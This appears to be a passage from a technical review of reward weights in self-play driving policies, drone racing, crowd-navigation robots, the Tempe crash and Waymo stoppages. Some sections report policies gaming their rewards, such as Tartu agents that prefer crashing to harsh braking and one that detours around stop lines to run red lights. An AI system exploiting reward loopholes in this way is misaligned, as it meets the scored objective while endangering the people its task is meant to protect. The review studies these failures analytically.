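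A policy trained on these penalties nevertheless drove 3 million km without an incident. The indifference point, which determines when a bad driver should give up, does not predict how often a good driver will crash. When there is a safe way through, a policy usually loses a fraction of a point by taking it and up to 4 points by crashing, so a competent policy takes the safe way. Massiani and colleagues proved that some finite penalty is enough to make an ideal controller do this. Gigaflow is the best evidence so far that a trained network can come close to that ideal.

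The amount of training seems to matter more than the exact penalty. In one test, all the vehicles had to merge from several blocked motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, they drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, every vehicle got through without incident. The ranges of the weights were the same throughout.

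The training method also makes better use of rare events by discarding about 80% of the experience, mostly uneventful driving from which the network would learn almost nothing. In a shorter experiment without this filter, the score on the LAV routes levelled off at a lower value, and in self-play agents failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

The single-vehicle theory did not guarantee that a collision penalty high enough for safe driving would also be low enough to keep the agents moving. In Gigaflow, a penalty equal to the reward for about 4 goals met both conditions. But most crashes in a simulator are avoidable, and Gigaflow has no ice, failed sensors or children hidden behind vans. On a real road, there might be no penalty that meets both conditions.

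### The Tartu reward

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested the same approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, with a detailed map of Tartu. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The one that avoided collisions better, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of simulated driving. They hope eventually to run the policy on a real car at the university.

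A waypoint is worth 0.25 points, and an agent has up to eight of them, about five seconds apart. A crash with another vehicle costs

C(1 + 0.1v)

with C between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, the most an agent can lose is 2 points, or 8 waypoints. If C is at least 0.5, the crash also ends the agent's run, so it loses any waypoints it had left.

The effort term subtracts up to 0.01 points for every 0.1-second step in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². An agent with C = 0.05 and the highest comfort weight loses 0.1 points for crashing at 10 m/s, and it can then carry on collecting waypoints. It loses 0.2 points for two seconds of harsh braking, so it does better to crash. If the weights are independent, about one agent in 20 draws a combination that makes crashing the better option.

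These agents take obstacles into account but may still choose to hit them. Suppose a stopped vehicle appears 13 metres ahead of the same agent, which has no room to steer around it. The simulator lets the agent brake at 1.33, 2.67 or 4 m/s². To stop in time, it has to brake at the hardest setting for about 1.8 seconds, which incurs a comfort penalty of 0.18 points. If it brakes at 2.67 m/s² instead, it avoids the comfort penalty but hits the vehicle at 5.5 m/s, for a collision penalty of 0.08. Under its weights, the agent therefore scores better by slowing down and hitting the vehicle than by stopping.

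The late swerve appears here too, but this time the designers intend it. Sisask and colleagues randomise the weights to create different kinds of drivers, including some who largely ignore collisions. Agents can't see each other's weights, so each has to allow for the possibility that the car ahead is one of these drivers. For the benchmark tests, they set C to 1.

### Tartu's results beside Gigaflow's

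The table shows the Transformer's results on the three sets of CARLA routes. The last two columns are infraction rates.

| Routes | Policy | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 29 | 84 | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| | Gigaflow | 93 | 97 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LAV | Tartu | 17 | 80 | 0.04 | 3.66 |
| | Gigaflow | 99 | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
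| Longest6 | Tartu | 23 | 67 | 0.10 | 2.82 |
| | Gigaflow | 92 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The driving scores are far apart, but the collision rates are similar. The Tartu policy hit or was hit by another vehicle 15 times, and in at least five cases it had little chance to avoid the collision. Three were rear-end collisions caused by the car behind, one was with a car in the wrong lane, and one occurred because the route began with the vehicles already touching. The lower scores come mostly from red-light and stop-sign violations and unfinished routes.

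The second Tartu network has a simpler design than the Transformer. It was trained on 630 years of driving, 11 times as much as the Transformer, but still collided more often on all three sets of routes, so more training is not enough by itself to ensure fewer collisions.

The policy left its route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to its waypoint. In another 17% it got stuck. Sometimes it stopped halfway round a tight bend even though it had enough room to finish. In other cases it pulled out to pass a slower vehicle while another was coming towards it, and both vehicles braked in time but then stayed where they were.

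The researchers blame such failures partly on the policy relying too much on others to cooperate. In training, the oncoming car was a copy of the same policy and could back off or edge aside, whereas CARLA's cars follow fixed rules. The result is the same standoff as in the junction game, except that the CARLA car never moves to end it. A higher collision weight would not help, since neither car was about to crash.

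### Reward faults and simulator differences

Most of the red-light violations reflect a difference between the simulator's rule and CARLA's, and are not evidence of a badly weighted reward. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations and found that in about 84% the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The simulator they trained the policy in penalises a car whose body overlaps the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction.

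The other 16% result from a real fault in the reward. In the training simulator, the stop line covers only the lanes entering the junction, so the policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line, and continue through the red light without a penalty.

A rough calculation shows why this detour can earn the car more reward. The reward also penalises driving against the direction of a lane, by up to 0.25 points per second at the highest weight. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would then lose about 0.5 points, compared with 1 point for crossing the red line. Waiting incurs neither penalty, but it delays waypoints worth about 0.05 points per second, so a ten-second wait can lose as much as the detour. Raising the red-light weight would not close the loophole, because the car never triggers that penalty. The researchers propose a new term that penalises driving through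 the junction while the light is red.

The weights do not explain why Gigaflow avoided this. At 10 m/s, its highest penalty for driving against traffic is about 0.28 points per second, and its red-light penalty also goes up to 1. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy hardly ever ran a red light.

Stop-sign violations are a mixture of the two. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers treat both as yield signs and give no penalty for driving past them. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was no vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car should have yielded and didn't.

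Further tests on the Tartu map confirm that the policy had not learned who has priority. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None led to a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59%. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. When every car runs the same policy, any way of settling who goes first works, so the reward doesn't favour the legal one, even though a human on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

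The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. It drove in front of pedestrians who were already crossing in 15% of cases. Sisask and colleagues could add a penalty for failing to stop for waiting pedestrians. Failing to yield at a stop line is harder to penalise, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning this from human driving instead.

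Simulator differences cannot account for the whole gap between the two systems. On Waymax, where scoring does not take red lights or stop signs into account, the Tartu policy still collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Of 56 Waymax failures the researchers examined, 32% involved the plain driving error of hitting the edge of the road, either by driving too close to it or by turning away from it too sharply.

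### Do the agents follow their weights?

A network that receives its reward weights as input may not use them. Sisask and colleagues checked whether the Transformer did, using records from the last tenth of its training.

Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 crashed much more often. Pairs in which both vehicles had such a weight made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. About 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle, but 49% of collisions did. When one vehicle had a weight this low, the other's weight made little difference.

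Agents with very low off-road penalty weights left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate was flat. Exact-penalty theory would predict this, because once the penalty exceeds the gain from leaving the road, raising it further has no effect. The remaining incidents are presumably mistakes rather than choices, so a higher weight would not prevent them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy with 200 random sets of weights on nuPlan scenes, grouped the resulting paths by similarity, and measured how well each setting predicted a path's group. The preferred position within the lane was the best predictor, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal, the weight on staying centred, and the comfort weight. For example, a car with a low comfort weight took tighter turns to stay in its lane. The collision weight was not among the top six. This may be because careful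 and careless drivers would take the same path in most ordinary traffic situations.

### Other self-play systems

A collision penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the goal reward, so the table gives both for a crash at 10 m/s. The third system, SPACeR, is described below.

| System | How the weights vary | Reward per goal | Penalty for a crash | Penalty in goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | random for each agent | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
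| Tartu | random for each agent | 0.25 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 |
| SPACeR test policies | fixed for each network | 0.5 or 1 | −0.1 to 0.75 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The tops of the ranges for Gigaflow and Tartu are closer in driving time than in number of waypoints. Tartu's waypoints are about five seconds apart, so collecting eight takes about 40 seconds. Gigaflow's are usually 20 to 200 metres apart, so collecting four takes about 44 seconds at 10 m/s with a typical gap of 110 metres. The bottoms of the ranges differ more. Gigaflow's speed term does not depend on the agent's weight, so even its most careless driver loses a point in a crash at 10 m/s, whereas Tartu's most careless driver loses almost nothing.

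What happens after a crash can matter more than the penalty. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) also gives each agent random weights, but an agent that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light has to stand still for the rest of the episode. Under that rule, the Tartu agent with C = 0.05 would no longer prefer to crash. With four waypoints left, it would lose 1.1 points from a crash instead of 0.1, so two seconds of harsh braking would be much better. Stopping every agent after a crash therefore makes the population more careful, even with the same weights, and leaves fewer reckless drivers to learn from.

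The policy in *Pictura* drives from simplified camera images rather than a list of nearby vehicles. It learned to slow down where something blocked its view and to speed up again once it could see the road was clear. A policy that always receives every vehicle's position gains nothing from this behaviour. For the parked van that hides an obstacle, what the car can observe may therefore matter as much as the weight of its collision penalty.

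In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use a policy trained with randomised penalties as a teacher. They train a larger network to copy the teacher's planned paths from simulated camera images, then adapt it to real images. On HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images, the larger network had the highest average score, 38.5 out of 100, just ahead of 38.1 for a network trained on human driving. On the hardest scenes it scored 21.6, while another network trained on human driving scored 32.5.

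Gigaflow uses the same equations of motion for every kind of road user and changes only the parameters. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians each their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

### SPACeR's 22 policies

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled sweep of the weights in self-play. It trained 22 networks of the same design, each for a billion steps. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 or 0.5. Collisions carried a penalty of 0, 0.375 or 0.75, or a bonus of 0.1, and the off-road penalty was varied in the same way. On the goal and collision terms alone, the lowest indifference point is 40%, for networks with the lower goal reward and the highest collision penalty. Networks with no collision penalty, or with a bonus, have no indifference point.

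Chang and colleagues needed a varied set of good and bad drivers to test whether simulated traffic would expose the bad ones, so they did not build these policies to compare weights. They give the number of policies as 18 in the main text and 22 in the appendix, and describe them as ranging from highly conservative to adversarial. However, they report results for all the test drivers together and not for each set of weights. Crash rates and delays for each policy would answer many of the questions that the hand checks leave open.

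They observe that agents rewarded for reaching a goal accelerate unnaturally to get there sooner. Their main system, SPACeR, therefore controls driving style differently, by penalising a policy when its actions differ from those of a model trained on human driving, much like the KL penalty in the merging experiments. On Waymo's realism test, SPACeR scored 0.741 overall, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation of human drivers. With this penalty in place, the researchers could drop the goal reward without losing realism.

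Gigaflow's results also suggest that speed is the least human part of its driving. On an earlier version of the same test, it scored 0.26 for realistic speed, while the recorded human drivers scored 0.56. In Waymax, it covered 7% more distance than the human drivers in the same scenes, and the Tartu Transformer covered 20% more. Neither system is rewarded for matching human speeds, and both are rewarded for reaching the next goal, which they do sooner by driving faster.

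### Choosing the weights after training

Reward conditioning may keep unskilled agents from learning to stay parked. With a single goal and a crash at 10 m/s, a Gigaflow agent should stay parked if it crashes on more than 20% of trips at the highest collision weight, or more than half at the lowest. Agents with low weights therefore get practice while the policy is still bad, and those with high weights benefit because all agents share one network. This would have the same effect as the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested, without a schedule to tune. It could plausibly explain why agents with high weights did not settle into staying parked, but neither study tested this directly.

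Choosing the weights after training also saves time. An engineer who finds the car too jerky can raise the comfort weight and retest the same network instead of training for another ten days. But the engineer still has to choose the weights, usually by trial and error.

Setting every reward weight to its maximum, as Sisask and colleagues did for their tests, is not necessarily the safest choice, because it also maximises the comfort weight, which discourages hard braking. Only the ratios between weights matter, and at these settings a crash at 10 m/s carries the same penalty as 20 seconds of harsh braking. Halving the comfort weight would raise that to 40 seconds. For their long-distance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the comfort weight to half its maximum and kept the collision weight at its maximum.

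The training range also limits which weights a designer can choose. Gigaflow's network was trained only on collision weights up to 3, so there is no reason to expect sensible driving at a weight of 3,000. A designer who wants a stricter driver than the range allows has to retrain the network. Some of the worst faults can't be corrected by changing the weights. The Tartu policy drove around red lights even with the red-light weight at its maximum, and no weight in its reward concerns priority at junctions.

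Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the policy drives like a recorded human, instead of guessing them. That should work for comfort and lane position, which visibly change the car's path, but it is much less promising for the collision weight. Recordings of good drivers contain hardly any crashes, and in ordinary traffic the collision weight was not among the six settings that most affected the car's path. Many collision weights would therefore fit the recordings about equally well, but lead to different driving mainly in the rare emergencies that the recordings leave out.

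## Evidence from physical robots and road vehicles

Recordings rarely capture the emergencies that would reveal a car's collision weight, and staging them on a public road would be unethical. The physical evidence therefore comes from a slow robot in a crowd, small racing drones, a fatal crash that federal investigators reconstructed second by second, and robotaxis that stopped in traffic.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

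*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports 488 runs in which a wheeled robot crossed six metres of a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. Signs warned the diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. The robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s, so the trip took at least 20 seconds.

Trautman compared four planners against people steering the robot by remote control. The noncooperative planner predicted each diner's path separately and looked for a quick, safe way around them, the approach criticised in the freezing-robot argument. Two cooperative planners predicted everyone's paths jointly, and the more elaborate one also allowed for several possible destinations per person. The reactive planner only drove straight ahead, and ten times a second it chose the highest speed at which it estimated the chance of a collision at 30% or less.

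Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. He counted each run he stopped as unsafe. In a dense crowd somebody is nearly always within a metre, so the result depended heavily on his judgement, and he had also designed the cooperative planners.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs (%) | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density (%) |
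|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| Cooperative, simple | 89 | 28 | 42 |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19 | 32 |

The last column adjusts for crowd density, because the noncooperative planner faced dense crowds more often. Trautman groups the runs by density, and 46% of the noncooperative planner's runs fell in the four densest groups, compared with 19% for the better cooperative planner. The adjusted figures use each planner's failure rate at each density to estimate how often it would have failed in the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. They are rough, because the better cooperative planner had only five runs in the two densest groups. On this estimate, ignoring mutual avoidance doubled the rate of unsafe runs, whereas the raw figures suggest it tripled.

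Many of the noncooperative planner's failures began with caution. It found no safe path through the crowd and moved slowly along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

Trautman measured efficiency by the time taken to cover the six metres, counting only completed runs. The noncooperative planner was fairly fast by this measure, mostly because it finished only when the crowd happened to leave a gap. The better cooperative planner was almost as fast as the human drivers at most densities. The reactive planner slowed sharply as the crowd grew and completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre, where it hardly moved until people left. Trautman doesn't count halts, so the trials don't show how often each planner froze.

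This robot was the most cautious of the four, even though it accepted a 30% chance of collision. Its estimates did not account for people stepping aside, so the risks it calculated were probably too high.

According to the thesis, the better cooperative planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. In the later journal article, Trautman and colleagues give a density of 0.8. The lower figure fits the data better, since all the planners in the safety comparison consistently failed above it.

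### Drones that race each other

The cafeteria trials compared ways of predicting people. They used no learned policy and did not change the weights. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation and flew it on real 220-gram drones at up to 22 m/s. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates.

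The reward gives 1 point per metre of progress towards the next gate. It also adds points for race position and subtracts points for fast rotation, flying within 20 centimetres of another drone, and crashing. The table gives typical amounts calculated from the published coefficients, assuming rotation is in radians per second and the speed-dependent part of the wall penalty has a coefficient of 1.

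| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| One second of progress at 15 m/s | +15 |
| One second in first place instead of second, among four drones | +0.125 |
| One second of rotating at 10 radians per second | −2.5 |
| One second at 20 m/s, 15 cm from another drone | −1.8 |
| Hitting another drone at 20 m/s | −1.2 |
| Hitting a wall at 20 m/s | −21 |

The penalty for hitting another drone therefore equals the reward for 1.2 metres of progress. The drones still avoid collisions because 90% of these crashes end the run in training. The objective discounts later rewards by 1.5% per step, at 50 steps a second, so the rest of a run at 15 m/s is worth about 20 points. Losing that progress is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty. With the same discounting, moving up one place is worth only about 0.17 points, so overtaking for position alone is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a crash by less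 than about one percentage point.

The policy trained against its own earlier versions and a fixed set of 20 other policies, some of which ignored opponents. In simulated races of one to eight identical drones, it crashed in 23% of cases on average, compared with 78% for policies trained alone. The solo-trained policies couldn't observe other drones, so this comparison mainly shows the value of seeing them. With four drones on the course, the solo-trained policies chose the same racing line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

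Four policies that trained together provide a more informative comparison. They avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on different racing lines, but when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. As with the Tartu cars that had never learned who has priority, behavior that works among training partners can fail with other agents.

Avoiding collisions took little extra time. In separate simulated races between different kinds of policies, the main policy averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, compared with 4.93 for the solo-trained policies.

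Geles and colleagues then held 18 real races with two to four drones, including nine against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The policy completed every race with two or three drones. In races with four, it averaged about 91% of the distance, whether or not one of the pilots was human. Schaepper completed every solo trial but averaged 53% of the distance against one autonomous drone and 58% against three. He said that falling behind early pushes human pilots into riskier lines.

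The researchers contrast this with the policy's steady safety margins and suggest that similar training could produce conservative behaviour around people. However, discounting may explain some of the steadiness. A point ten seconds away is worth about 0.0005 points now, so the final result has almost no effect on the return the policy is trained to maximise, and there is little incentive to take risks when behind. The comparison with Schaepper is also uneven, because he flew by onboard video while the drones received everyone's position from a tracking system.

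Drone races are a limited test of cautious driving because all the drones travel in the same direction around a known course, none has a legal duty to give way, and a crash destroys only equipment. Completing 91% of the distance is a good result in a race but would be very poor in traffic. The races are better evidence that a fast policy can leave room for others without losing much time.

### The braking limits in the Tempe crash

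On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes an explicit trade-off between avoiding harsh braking and avoiding a collision. The software is long out of date, but few deployed designs are documented in as much detail.

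The system defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it delayed its planned braking for one second. This "action suppression" gave the system time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the human operator a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. If the danger remained after the second had passed, the system applied its maximum permitted braking only if that would prevent the crash. If it would not, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.

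Uber told investigators that it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The final rule resembles a flat collision penalty, which is no smaller for a milder crash. However, the investigators describe fixed limits and rules, and nothing indicates that Uber derived them from a weighted objective.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s. It hit the woman at 17.4 m/s. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when suppression began, and it was already slowing at roughly 1.2 m/s² for a planned turn. From these figures, it is possible to estimate what different rules would have done, ignoring her own movement:

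| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 17.4 |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | about 13.5 |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | about 9.6 |

Removing the delay would have helped, but with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would still have taken more than a second to reach full permitted force. Stopping in the remaining distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police estimated the car could achieve on that road.

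Perception errors used up most of the available time. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, and the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later replayed the sensor data through revised software, which identified her 88 metres away. Stopping from 20 m/s within that distance requires braking at only 2.3 m/s², so the emergency limits would not have mattered if the software had perceived her correctly.

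The NTSB gives the probable cause as a separate failure of human oversight, in which the operator did not monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s in the other three.

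After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms. But testing had resumed only at speeds up to 25 mph (11 m/s), so the original worry about false alarms may still have been justified at 20 m/s.

### Robotaxis that stop and robotaxis that push on

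On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks and warns that hundreds of stalled cars could be a hazard in an earthquake or fire.

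A rule that is harmless for one car can fail when the whole fleet follows it at once. Waymo has not published the real rates, but suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 120. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue. Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to free them in a particular order. This resembles the deadlocks in the experiments with small robots, although a lack of remote replies would not cause those.

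Waymo responded by announcing a software update that would give its cars more information about regional power cuts and let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. InsideEVs quotes the company as saying that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". Waymo clearly relaxed a cautious rule because it caused too many stops. But the rule concerned when to ask for help, and Waymo did not say that it had changed any weight on collisions, progress or comfort.

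Other stoppages are harder to interpret. In March 2026, witnesses in Culver City, California, saw Waymo cars repeatedly get stuck while turning right at one junction, and FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* says the technical cause was unclear. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, some until their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which can block a car however cautiously it drives.

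Waymo's cars have also kept going when they should have held back. On 6 November 2026, one tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing freeway traffic to let officers clear debris. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers used their vehicles to block it, and it then stayed behind them. California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. It also issued a recall, delivered as a software update, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, attributes the behaviour to software that can't always interpret unfamiliar situations.

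None of these accounts connects the November incident to the earlier update, so they don't show that Waymo made its cars less timid by making them reckless. A car that fails to recognise a police roadblock can drive past it under almost any set of weights. The same failure to understand a scene can make a car stop in one place and keep driving in another.

### Real machines, real people and fixed weights

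Physical trials expose problems that simulators leave out. In the cafeteria, Trautman also tried a popular method that guarantees collision-free movement among robots that all follow it, but it was unsafe even with a single pedestrian. This was partly because the position measurements were noisy and partly because people do not choose their speeds by the method's rules. Diners in a crowd also barely noticed the robot in its original form. People can only make room for a robot they have seen, and changing the weights in its objective does not make it more visible. Trautman gave the robot extra camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat to make it look more like a person.

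For drones, one of the missing effects is downwash, the air they push downwards. Geles and colleagues tested this with two drones flying in circles, one of them half a metre above the other. When its policy was trained without simulated downwash, the lower drone held its height alone but not when following the upper drone. When training included downwash, the lower drone held its height and sped up to escape the disturbed air.

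None of these physical trials varied the weights. In simulation, the drone researchers tested several values of the coefficient that scales the speed-dependent part of the penalties for closeness and for hitting another drone, and found that higher values made flying slower and safer. The Def-MARL drone trials compared planning methods, not penalties. On the road, a company may change its perception, maps, rules and remote support in the same update, so even a clear change in behaviour would be weak evidence about the effect of any one weight.

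A physical sweep would need about 200 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe runs from 20% to 10%. Five settings would take 1,000 runs, twice as many as Trautman collected in roughly three months. Reward conditioning would avoid training a new policy for each setting, and using slow robots or small drones would keep the collisions minor. The same experiment with cars on public roads would mean deliberately driving with weights the researchers expect to be worse.
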